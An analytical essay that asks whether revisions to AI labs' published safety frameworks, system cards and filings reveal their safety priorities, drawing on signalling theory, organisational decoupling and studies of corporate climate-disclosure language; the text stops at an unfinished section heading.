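# What changes in AI labs' public safety language reveal about their priorities

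## What AI labs publish about safety and what could be checked against it

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish a great deal about the dangers of their products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish research on how their models can fail, a test report with each major model, and a policy on which capabilities they consider dangerous. Journalists, regulators and researchers read revisions to these documents most closely, because a dropped promise looks like a sign that a lab cares less about safety than it used to.

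Whether changes in a lab's safety language reveal its priorities depends on how that language and the lab's safety investment move together. *Safety language* is what a lab says publicly about the risks of its AI systems and how it addresses them. *Safety investment* is the compute, staff, testing time and money a lab gives to safety, plus the delays or lost sales it accepts for it. Anyone can download the language, but labs have released only scattered figures on the investment, which is the main reason people study the language.

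### The kinds of document

Blog posts and research pages are the least constrained kind. Researchers and communications staff write them for possible recruits, customers, legislators and other scientists, and post them whenever there is something to announce. For most of the field's history, a false claim in a blog post did some damage to a lab's reputation but had few other consequences. That has changed somewhat in California, where *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of a 2025 law known as SB 53, bars developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. The ban applies to any format, including blog posts. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and much of what labs post is hopes and opinions that nobody could prove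 false.

Older laws can also apply to a lab's public assurances. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure and closely monitored environments. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

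A system card, or model card, is the report a lab publishes with a model on how it tested the model and what it found. The teams that ran the tests supply most of the content, and the readers are outside researchers, business customers and, increasingly, regulators. Anthropic issues one with each new model family and publishes separate risk reports every three to six months. California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, all by the day of release. A system card that contains these summaries satisfies the law. But a developer can comply without disclosing how many people ran the tests, for how long, or with how much compute. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers write most of the required disclosures themselves. California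 does not require an audit or any other check of the contents.

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, traces the idea to its own work in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. Four more joined them later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework. Policy and safety staff write these documents for governments, other labs and their own colleagues. Anthropic describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as both an internal guidebook and a model for the industry.

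Labs revise their frameworks often. Anthropic took thirteen months to move from version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to version 2.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and by 8 July the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). SB 53 requires large developers to review their framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

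A lab that fails to follow its own framework or makes a banned false statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Legislators cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Penalties can add up over many violations, and a finding of dishonesty would hurt a lab in other ways, but the fine alone is unlikely to make labs more careful about what they write.

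Anthropic now has two safety frameworks, which complicates comparisons between versions. It wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to satisfy SB 53 and similar rules. It calls the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so it can soften that policy without changing the text that the state enforces.

Most of the rules in usage policies bind the customer. Legal and policy staff write them to set out what people may not do with a model, and amend them as new kinds of misuse appear. Such a rule can hardly be false, but it can give the false impression that the company enforces it, and outsiders seldom see enough of the enforcement to judge. Restrictions on use can still be expensive for the company. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors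 include human extinction*). The company had refused to allow its models to be used for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Tax forms matter for only a few labs, mainly OpenAI, whose structure includes a nonprofit foundation. American nonprofits file a Form 990 every year, with a short statement of their mission and a breakdown of spending by programme. Finance staff and accountants prepare it for the tax authority, an officer signs it under penalty of perjury, and the public can read it. Its use as a check is limited because it covers the nonprofit, not the company that makes the models.

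Stock-market filings carry the heaviest consequences for false statements. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on a form called the S-1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, names two outside law firms on its cover as well as the company's own lawyers. A company amends its registration statement until the sale, then files quarterly and annual reports instead. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* lets a buyer of the shares sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares if the statement contained an untrue material fact when it took effect, or left out one that it needed. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has no such defence.

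All this protects investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly because securities law treats a risk as "material" to the extent that it would matter to someone deciding whether to buy the stock.

### What safety investment consists of

A lab can invest in safety by giving safety work a share of its compute, the time on specialised chips that all AI research needs. It can also hire safety staff, allow time for testing between when a model is ready and when customers get it, and spend money on outside evaluators, grants and security. Finally, it can hold back a product and accept the delay or lost sales.

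The amount of compute a lab gives to safety can rise while safety's share of total compute falls. Suppose a lab's total compute grows tenfold in two years and its safety teams get five times as much as before. Safety's share has then halved, so a spokesperson could accurately cite the increase and a critic could accurately cite the decline.

Labs can also replace one safety resource with another. Anthropic told investors, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A lab in that position might stop hiring safety researchers and put a lot of compute into automated ones. It might then get more safety work done than before, or get less done and not notice. Similarly, a lab that cuts its testing from a month to a week may have learned to run its tests in parallel or may have been in a hurry, and the shorter time alone doesn't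 show which.

Accepted delay differs from the other parts of safety investment because it uses no resources. Anthropic's quarrel with the federal government put sales at risk without adding researchers or chips to its safety work. Another lab could double its safety staff and never let them delay a launch. Nobody can say which of the two invests more in safety without specifying which part they mean, because the parts have no common measure.

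Safety spending is also hard to separate from product spending. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab can count the cost as either. A lab under pressure to show commitment to safety has an obvious reason to count it as safety spending.

### Three claims that people run together

When a commentator says that a lab's new wording "reveals its priorities", the remark can mean any of three things.

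The mildest claim is that wording shows what a lab wants to be seen caring about. This is close to true by definition, since the company chose the words and published them, but it leaves open which audience the lab has in mind. Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the S-1 closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. Nolan was struck that a firm selling shares would warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" at all. The two views are compatible, because the warning is there but brief, and investors may not like costly caution.

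Labs that write more about safety, or write about it more firmly, may not invest more in it than other labs. Of the twelve companies with a framework in METR's comparison, eight had stated conditions under which they would halt the development of a model. Magic, a small start-up, was among the eight and Amazon was not, but that is not enough to conclude that Magic spends more on safety than Amazon.

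The last claim, about change, is that when a lab's wording weakens or strengthens, its investment has moved the same way. This can hold even where the claim about levels fails, because a lab that always exaggerates by the same margin would still give a usable signal each time its tone shifted. It can also fail where the claim about levels holds, for instance when a serious lab rewrites its policy because a new law has come into force and its lawyers want fewer promises in it. News coverage of a revised policy usually takes the claim about change for granted, and the following sections test it. They also consider the claim about levels where resource figures are available to compare with the text. For both claims, it matters a great deal whether making or breaking a given statement has consequences for the lab, since a promise with no consequences either way (economists call it cheap talk)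 need not track anything.

### Greenwashing and its relatives

People suspected companies of talking better than they act long before AI, and there are several words for the practice. *Greenwashing* is presenting a company as greener than its conduct shows. *Ethics-washing* applied the idea to technology firms in the late 2010s, when many were adopting ethical principles and appointing advisory boards, which critics suspected were meant to make the firms look responsible and keep regulators away. An essay on the MIT Media Lab's website called this "machinewashing" and gave as examples Google's seven AI principles and an ethics panel at the software company SAP. The newest term, *safety-washing*, means presenting an AI company as more careful than its conduct shows. Scholl proposed the word in *Safetywashing* (2022), worried that as AI safety drew more money and attention, more people would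 have reason to pass off their projects as part of the field. Because all these words describe a gap between talk and conduct, nobody can establish a case of safety-washing from the talk alone. The gap can also run the other way. Some companies do environmental work and keep quiet about it, which is known as *greenhushing*, and a lab could do the same with safety.

### How people read weakened wording

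The most debated case is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, in the newsletter TechTrenches, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. The 2026 version replaced that commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and then grades itself on.

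TechTrenches takes this as a retreat. On this reading, the company promised to pause when it was worth around $4 billion and had little to lose by pausing, then dropped the promise once it had a great deal to lose. People who read the change this way think removing the promise matters because it did mean something.

Others think the labs' safety language has always been empty. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, comes close to this view of frameworks in general. Fortune (2026) quoted Johnston describing the minimum required by SB 53 as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", changing it as needed, and not violating it or lying about it. A commitment is weak if a company can rewrite it before it constrains what the company does. Sceptics can add that Anthropic had already reserved the right, in the 2025 version of its framework, to lower its safeguards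 if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones.

Anthropic's defenders call the new text more candid. According to TechTrenches, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer seemed to make sense given what competitors were doing. The layout of version 3.0 fits that explanation, since it puts recommendations for the whole industry and Anthropic's own roadmap in separate sections. On this view, the older policy mixed up what one lab can do alone with what would be safe only if everyone did it, and readers learn more from a modest promise that the company expects to keep.

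These readings lead to different expectations about investment. If the new wording marks a retreat, we should see cuts to safety staff, compute or testing time around the time of the change, or releases of models that the old text would have prohibited. If the old wording never affected what the company did, investment should continue as before. If the company is being more candid, investment should also hold steady, but the company should keep its new promises more often than it kept the old ones.

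However, the edit can be both a retreat and a candid statement. Suppose Anthropic's staff, compute and testing all stayed the same through February 2026, and the company was simply being honest that it would not stop alone. It would still have disclosed that it was less willing to accept delay than its earlier policy implied, and accepting delay is part of investing in safety. The edit cannot show whether that willingness fell in 2026 or had never existed.

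## When a change of wording carries information

Economists and political scientists have long studied how much a listener can learn from a speaker who has reasons to mislead. Their theories show what a reader would have to know before treating any change in wording as evidence, though they can't establish why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk, which a speaker can make or break without penalty, can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain when in *Cheap Talk*, using the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people find it miserable, Sally has no reason to lie, and the employer can just ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor performance, Sally will claim high ability whether or not she has it,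 so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

An AI lab is like the second Sally when it addresses people who reward it for seeming careful and can't check whether it is. It is a little closer to the first Sally when it addresses recruits, because a researcher who joins for the safety work and finds none may quit and say why.

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes the case between these extremes, where the speaker wants the listener to believe something slightly better than the truth. In that case, only rough statements can be credible. In a standard version of their model, applied here to labs, a lab's real commitment to safety is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the lab wants readers to believe it is 0.1 higher. If readers trusted exact claims, every lab would add 0.1, readers would learn to subtract it, and labs would add more.

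Two broad phrases can still inform readers. Labs below 0.3 say that they do some safety work, and labs above 0.3 say that safety is central to them. Readers who see the weaker phrase guess 0.15, the middle of its range, and readers who see the stronger one guess 0.65. A lab at 0.2 wants readers to believe it is at 0.3. Because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the lab truthfully chooses the weaker phrase. But once labs want to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, they all choose the stronger phrase, and readers learn nothing from it.

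If labs' public language works like this, readers can learn almost nothing from small changes in emphasis, but they may learn something from a shift between broad categories. How much they learn depends on how badly the lab wants to impress, which can also change. A lab that starts courting a new group of customers may change its wording without changing its commitment to safety.

Ignoring cheap talk altogether is always consistent with rational behaviour, because a speaker whom listeners ignore may as well babble, and listeners are right to ignore babble. People who consider safety frameworks empty are in effect describing this outcome. Farrell and Rabin think it describes people's behaviour poorly when the speaker has no reason to lie. They argue that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

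Promises face a further test because they concern what the speaker will do later. Farrell and Rabin call a message "self-committing" if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. Two friends' plan to meet at a restaurant passes easily. A lab's promise to pause if its models become too dangerous does not obviously pass, since the lab could gain goodwill from the promise and still prefer to keep going when the time came. A promise to pause if every competitor does may pass, because a lab that fears a race might want to stop once the others had. But a lab that planned to break this promise would also want its competitors to believe it, so they would have reason to doubt it.

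### Costly signals

Listeners can learn more from a message when the speaker has to give something up to send it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that this works only if speakers who have the quality being signaled give up less than those who merely want to appear to have it.

The paper's example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. The employer cannot tell them apart but can see how much education each worker has. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers only *y*/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

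A less productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\** with the education and 1 without it, so these workers skip it if *y\** is above 1. More productive workers end up with 2 − *y\**/2 if they get it, which is more than 1 as long as *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. The employer can't tell the groups apart if *y\** is below 1, because everyone gets the education, or if it is above 2, because nobody does.

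A lab's rule that every new model must go through eight weeks of testing before release could signal that the lab takes testing seriously. A lab that wanted to run those tests anyway gives up little by following the rule, while one that considers them a formality gives up eight weeks of sales. A polished report on responsible AI costs both labs about the same, so it does not distinguish them. California's fine of up to $1 million for breaking a published framework is also too small to distinguish large labs, because one that never intended to keep its word could afford it.

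Spence was writing about people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. Labs are few and publish constantly, so reputation could help make their statements credible, as signalling costs do in the job market. But that works only if outsiders eventually find out which statements were true, and they seldom do.

Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes a continuum from cheap talk to statements that listeners can verify. When statements are verifiable, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A lab's blog post about the importance of safety is close to cheap talk, while a test result that an outside evaluator has reproduced is close to the verifiable end.

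### *Decoding Intentions* and the labs

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The report is for policymakers who need to judge what governments and companies intend. It defines a costly signal as one whose sender would suffer political, reputational or financial damage by backing down.

The report uses four costly signaling mechanisms. A sender can tie its hands by making a public commitment that it would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the start, for instance by building testing facilities. Installment costs fall due later, as when a company agrees to continuing checks on its systems. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can earn them back, as might happen with interpretability research. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) tested all four experimentally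 and found that each could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low.

In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. Researchers interested in the model's risks received the card well, but Imbrie and colleagues judged it less successful as a signal of the company's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. That release had made competitors hurry. Google, for example, created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster. Someone who read only the system card would not have learned about these effects of ChatGPT's release.

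Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similarly capable. The report classes the lost revenue as an installment cost and concludes that accepting it made the company's safety commitments more credible. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes a similar, later account from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said that an early Claude existed in 2022, before ChatGPT, and that the company held it back for fear of starting an arms race, a decision he called "very commercially expensive".

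The comparison supports the view that a company's conduct can be stronger evidence than its documents, but the Claude episode is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it gave up, and a chief executive loses nothing by describing the cost as Amodei did. A young company might also hold back a product because it isn't ready to serve millions of users. Outsiders also can't read a delay as a signal until they know there was a finished model to delay.

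Helen Toner, one of the three authors, also had a stake in the matter because she sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until late 2023 (Fortune, 2024). The *New York Times* (2023) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's, and reprimanded Toner for it. A few weeks later the board, including Toner, briefly removed Altman. A director who criticises her own organisation is usually more believable, but relations on this board were already bad. Altman's complaint still suggests that OpenAI's leadership cared how outsiders rated its safety work, which also gives a lab a reason to exaggerate that work.

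Most of a safety framework consists of promises meant to limit what the lab can do later. The lab faces a penalty only if it breaks a promise, and it can often avoid that penalty by deleting the promise first. A promise therefore constrains the lab only as much as the penalty for removing it does. If the public forgives an edit more readily than a breach, a lab that expects to break a promise will edit it instead.

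*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two further ways a commitment can lose its force. The paper is about whether the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI against them, but the problems also apply to companies. The first, the "power shift" problem, is that the gains from breaking a promise can grow until they exceed any penalty that seemed large when the promise was made. TechTrenches describes Anthropic's dropped pause in similar terms.

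The "type shift" problem is that a lab's intentions can change, because different people take charge or because the same people come to want different things. A lab can make a promise sincerely and no longer intend to keep it three years later. If a lab deletes a promise to pause, it may be more tempted to break the promise or less committed to keeping it. Only the weaker commitment is a change in priorities as people usually mean it, though the pause is equally likely in both cases.

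### Decoupling and greenhushing

Signalling theory treats the speaker as a single agent with a plan, but large organisations often don't behave like one. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many formal structures exist because society expects them. Organisations gain legitimacy and resources by adopting these structures, whether or not the structures help with the work. To keep that legitimacy without disrupting the work, they let their daily activities diverge from the structures, a practice sociologists call *decoupling*.

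Share buybacks are a well-documented case. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they controlled their managers, and many formally adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. Some followed through, but others bought few or no shares, and investors could not tell from the announcements alone which companies would do so.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation does what its policy requires but doesn't achieve the policy's purpose. A lab that skipped the tests in its framework would have the first kind of gap, while a lab that ran every test would have the second if the tests could not detect the dangers they were meant for. The second lab's safety investment would be real and its public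 description of it accurate, but the investment would not make the public safer.

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, expects gaps between means and ends mainly where outsiders and even participants struggle to trace cause and effect. AI safety fits that description, since nobody can yet say with confidence which tests prevent which harms. Bromley and Powell argue that organisations in this position grow more complex internally, constantly reform themselves and often divert resources from their core goals. Anthropic's frequent revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy could be an example of such constant reform. But a company that was learning quickly would also revise its policy often, so the pace of revision is poor evidence either way.

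Decoupling can happen without any intention to deceive. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations. It found that companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. It also found that when a company left its response to local units without coordinating them, the gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or could emerge without anyone planning it. Something similar could happen at a lab if the policy team promised a review that the product team had never scheduled.

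Decoupling means that an edit can close a gap between what a lab says and what it does, as well as open one. If a lab had never carried out a promised review, deleting the promise would make the text more accurate without changing the lab's conduct.

Greenhushing, the reverse of greenwashing, means keeping quiet about real environmental work. A company might do this because any claim invites people to look for exceptions, or because some of its customers dislike the subject. A lab has comparable reasons to say little about its safety work. A detailed account of its safeguards may help attackers, a plaintiff may quote a published promise, and an administration hostile to regulation may hold talk of catastrophe against the lab. A lab might therefore delete a paragraph about its testing while running more tests than before.

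When disclosure has drawbacks for a lab, its silence about safety testing does not reliably indicate a bad record, because labs with good records may stay quiet too. If a lab could prove that it tests thoroughly and would lose nothing by doing so, its silence presumably means it has something to hide.

### Updating on a deleted phrase

How much a deletion should change a reader's mind depends on how often labs that now give safety less priority make such deletions, and how often other labs do. The following example shows how the two rates interact. All its inputs are invented because nobody has measured the real values.

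Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that safety became a lower priority at a lab over the past year. Suppose also that 30% of labs where this happened delete a certain safety phrase, as do 15% of labs where it did not. Out of 100 such labs, safety became a lower priority at 40, and 12 of those delete the phrase. Nine of the other 60 also delete it. Safety became a lower priority at 12 of the 21 labs that delete the phrase, so a reader who sees the deletion should raise the estimate from 40% to 57%.

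Now suppose the lab has started writing for a new audience, such as investors or a regulator, and that this change leads 25% of labs with unchanged priorities to delete the phrase. That is 15 of the 60. Of the 27 labs that now delete it, 12 are labs whose priorities fell, so the estimate is 44%, barely above where it started. The same edit is weaker evidence here because it has another common explanation.

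| Deletion rate where priorities fell | Deletion rate where they did not | Estimate after a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 57% |
| 30% | 25% | 44% |

The reader should also update slightly when a lab keeps the phrase. With the original figures, 79 of the 100 labs keep it, and 28 of those give safety lower priority, so the estimate falls from 40% to 35%. Someone who writes about every deletion but never mentions the phrases that stayed will end up too pessimistic.

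Several deletions can be stronger evidence than one, but only if they have separate causes. Two independent deletions with the original rates would bring the estimate to 73%. If a law firm rewrote the whole document in a week and removed twenty cautious phrases, those deletions are much closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

The rates may also shift once people start watching. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists problems with signals in this field, including how easily developers can fake them and how their meaning changes over time under perverse incentives. A lab that knows journalists search each new version for the word "pause" can keep the word and weaken the sentence around it.

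### What makes a change informative

A change of wording is informative about a lab's priorities when labs whose priorities have shifted make that change much more or much less often than labs whose priorities have stayed the same.

Deleting a specific statement is more informative than deleting a vague one. An editor may cut "we take safety extremely seriously" for style, but is unlikely to cut "we will repeat these tests every four months" without asking the people who run the tests. Deleting the specific sentence therefore has fewer innocent explanations, and an outsider can check later whether the tests continued. TechTrenches relies on this point when it calls the pause commitment the one line in Anthropic's 2023 policy that bound the company, and the rest a description of process. If that is right, a reader learns more from the loss of this line than from the loss of several others.

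A change is also more informative if it would be hard to reverse. A lab can restore a deleted sentence in an afternoon, so it may delete one without much thought. Breaking up the team that the sentence described is harder to undo, because the lab would have to recruit again, so it has less reason to break up the team unless it expects its new priorities to last.

Legal liability makes it more informative when a lab adds or keeps a claim, and less informative when it deletes one. If a false statement can lead to a lawsuit, a lab that does little testing has a reason not to claim that it does a lot, so the claims that remain are more believable. But the same threat leads lawyers to remove promises even at careful labs. This is the kind of pressure that raises the 15% to 25% in the example above.

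A lab's statements against its own interest are informative because the usual reason for doubting a lab, that it wants to look good, does not apply to them. A lab has little to gain by falsely reporting that its safeguards failed a test. But whether a statement is against a lab's interest depends on the audience. A sentence that makes a lab look less cautious will disappoint safety researchers but may please investors, so a reader has to know which group the lab was trying to win over before judging whether the sentence was against its interest.

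### Removing a promise and adding one

Readers can probably learn more from a promise a lab removes than from one it adds. Nearly every lab benefits from sounding careful, so labs have reason to add reassuring sentences whether safety is becoming more important to them, less important, or neither. Removing a promise attracts criticism, so a lab that only wanted to look good, or whose priorities hadn't changed, would prefer to leave it in.

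However, labs have many ordinary reasons to remove text. They merge documents, replace outdated tests and move details into other reports, and a new law can make a voluntary promise redundant. A lab that has come to care less about safety can also leave a promise in place and ignore it. A fair number of the labs that delete promises may take them seriously enough not to publish ones they might break.

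A lab also constrains itself when it adds a dated, checkable commitment to a framework that California enforces. Regulators can penalise the lab for breaking the commitment, and its own staff can cite it when they want a launch delayed. A lab that did not intend to comply would have little reason to add one.

People disagree about whether removing or adding a promise reveals more about a lab's priorities, mostly because they compare a specific promise that a lab removed with a vague one that it added. In that comparison, the removal is better evidence. When the two promises are equally specific and the state enforces the document, the addition is probably better evidence, because liability gives every lab a reason to remove promises, but only labs that expect to comply have a reason to add them. Liability is a weaker reason to remove a promise from a voluntary policy, and adding one carries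 less risk, so there the removal is again better evidence.

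## What studies of corporate climate language found

Nobody knows how often careful or careless AI labs delete safety promises. Researchers who study climate disclosure have better evidence, because they can compare what a company writes with what it emits. Thousands of listed companies mention climate change in their reports, and many also publish their emissions. Some of their wording reflects their conduct. But the wording also depends on whom they are addressing and how much criticism they face, and those influences are hard to separate from their priorities.

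### Turning text into numbers

The simplest method is to count keywords. A researcher draws up a list of terms, counts them in each document and divides by the document's length, so that long reports don't score higher just for being long. Anyone can check the result, but the count ignores context. In *ClimateBert*, Webersinke, Kraus and colleagues (2021) point out that words such as "environment", "sustainable" and "climate" are ambiguous. A count of "environment", for example, would include a report that blames poor sales on the "business environment".

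A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without needing a list of words to look for, and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, applied one to 180 of the oil company's documents. They found that its public statements overemphasised some subjects, including climate "risk" and consumers' "demand" for energy, and avoided others. A topic model can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. But the researcher names the groups after reading them, and usually chooses how many there are, so two people can interpret the same documents differently.

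To train a classifier, people sort a sample of paragraphs into categories, and a program learns to sort the rest the same way. Much of the recent work on climate reports uses ClimateBERT, a language model that Webersinke and colleagues built.

The researchers started with DistilRoBERTa, a small model that had already learned general English, and trained it further on 2,046,523 paragraphs about climate. Half of these came from news articles, and the rest from research abstracts and the reports of more than 600 companies. In this stage, called pretraining, the program hides some words and the model learns to guess them from the surrounding words. The extra training reduced the model's uncertainty about a hidden word in a climate text from roughly that of choosing among nine equally likely words to that of choosing among three.

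Pretraining teaches the model how people write about climate, but the model needs labeled examples to learn which distinctions a researcher cares about. At least four experts read each of 1,220 hand-picked paragraphs from company reports and marked whether it was about climate. The researchers trained the model on 90% of these paragraphs, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this 60 times with different random splits. They scored it with F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls when the model flags paragraphs it shouldn't or misses paragraphs it should flag.

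The best version of ClimateBERT scored 0.991, against 0.986 for the same model without climate training. The reported 35.71% cut in the error rate is correct, but both models were nearly perfect at this task. The models did worse at deciding whether a paragraph presented climate change as a risk, an opportunity or neither, where the best score was only 0.838, up from 0.825.

### The cheap-talk index

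Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, used ClimateBERT to measure how vague companies' climate commitments are. One classifier picks out paragraphs about climate, another marks the ones that contain a commitment, and another marks each as specific or non-specific. The cheap-talk index (CTI) for company *i* in year *t* is

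CTI(*i*, *t*) = non-specific commitments(*i*, *t*) ÷ all commitments(*i*, *t*)

Suppose a company's annual report has 20 paragraphs with climate commitments. Twelve are specific, such as a promise to cut factory emissions by 30% by 2030, and eight are vague, such as a promise to work towards a greener future. The index is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40. If the company deletes six specific paragraphs the next year, the index rises to 8 ÷ 14, or 0.57. If it deletes four vague ones instead, the index falls to 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25, even if the company's actions stay the same.

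The index doesn't measure how much a company has promised. A company whose only commitment is vague scores 1.0, while one with fifty vague commitments and fifty specific ones scores 0.5. The labels are also broader than their names suggest. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek, 2025) lists their definitions. A "commitment" can be a target or an action already taken, so a vague paragraph about an expensive project counts as cheap talk. A paragraph is "specific" if it gives clear, tangible details about the company. The index's creators used a description that sounds stricter in an article for PRI, a network of investors, where they called specific commitments "numerical and quantifiable".

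The study covered 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from the companies in the MSCI World index, which are large and medium-sized firms in developed countries. Over the whole period, companies with a higher cheap-talk index did not increase their emissions faster than others in the same country and sector. In slides presenting the results, Bingler and colleagues conclude that "cheap talkers increase emissions more", but their tables support this only for the later years.

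Vague promises were related to companies' total emissions, which include those of suppliers and customers, from 2017 to 2020. For emissions from the companies' own operations and the energy they bought, the relation was clear in one version of the analysis and absent in the other. Vague promises may have become a better indicator of emissions once most large companies were under pressure to promise something. But a relation that appears in only four of eleven years could also be a coincidence, and some of the emissions figures are estimates.

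The index was more consistently related to bad publicity. Companies with more negative environmental coverage made vaguer commitments in the same year, both over the whole period and in the later years. The researchers had expected this because they thought companies use cheap talk to repair their reputations. A high index was also followed by more negative coverage the next year, but that relation was weaker. Over the whole period, chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 8% of the time.

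Companies in voluntary schemes did not make clearer promises than others. Those that supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, which issued recommendations on what to report, had an index about 0.04 higher than otherwise similar companies. Those that had announced climate targets approved by an outside body did not differ from the rest. The index was about 0.04 lower for companies that Climate Action 100+, a coalition of large investors, had chosen to pressure. This fits the idea that companies write more carefully when they expect questions from someone with influence over them, but the companies the coalition chose may also have differed in other ways.

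### Errors in the measuring instrument

These results depend on classifiers that make mistakes. Calamai and colleagues tested six methods on 29 collections of labelled climate texts. The best, a version of DistilRoBERTa trained on each collection, had an average F1 score of 74.7%. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from 2024, scored 69.8% with instructions but no training examples. A much older method, based only on how often each word occurs, scored 69.2%.

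That last result counts against the argument that keywords miss too much. The old method learns from labelled examples which words matter, so it is better than a list written by hand, but neither uses context. Calamai and colleagues conclude that most examples in these collections are easy. A classifier may therefore do well on them and still fail on a carefully drafted sentence that sounds firmer than it is.

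They also checked 503 of GPT-4o-mini's apparent errors by hand. The model was wrong in 44.6%, the human label was wrong in 16.6%, and in the other 38.8% more than one label could fit or the right one was unclear. Current models would probably make fewer real mistakes, but a better model can't resolve people's disagreements about what counts as a commitment. It may even score worse than a model trained on the same labels, which can learn the labellers' quirks.

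When tracking changes over time, a shifting error rate is a bigger problem than a constant one. Suppose 40% of a company's commitments are vague, and the classifier gets 10% of the vague ones and 10% of the specific ones wrong. The measured index is 0.42. Now suppose the company's lawyers adopt a new template, and the unfamiliar phrasing leads the classifier to mistake 20% of the specific commitments for vague ones. The index rises to 0.48 even though the commitments are as specific as before.

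In *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity*, Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026) compared sustainability reports from fifty of the largest companies in the euro area before and after a European Union directive made such reporting mandatory and more detailed. The median cheap-talk index rose from 0.550 to 0.592, a smaller rise than in the invented example above. Before the directive, the reports had about three sentences on climate opportunities for every two on climate risks. Afterward, the numbers were roughly equal.

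Bax and colleagues read the change as a move towards symbolic language, but they acknowledge that legal caution or standard templates could also explain it. They had only one year of reports under the new rules and no comparison group. They also scored single sentences with classifiers trained on whole paragraphs. A sentence can look vague when the figure that makes it specific is in the next one.

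The study did not test whether the companies did less about climate change once the directive applied. If AI labs' commitments became vaguer after California's SB 53 took effect, the same explanations could account for the change.

### When talk predicted cuts

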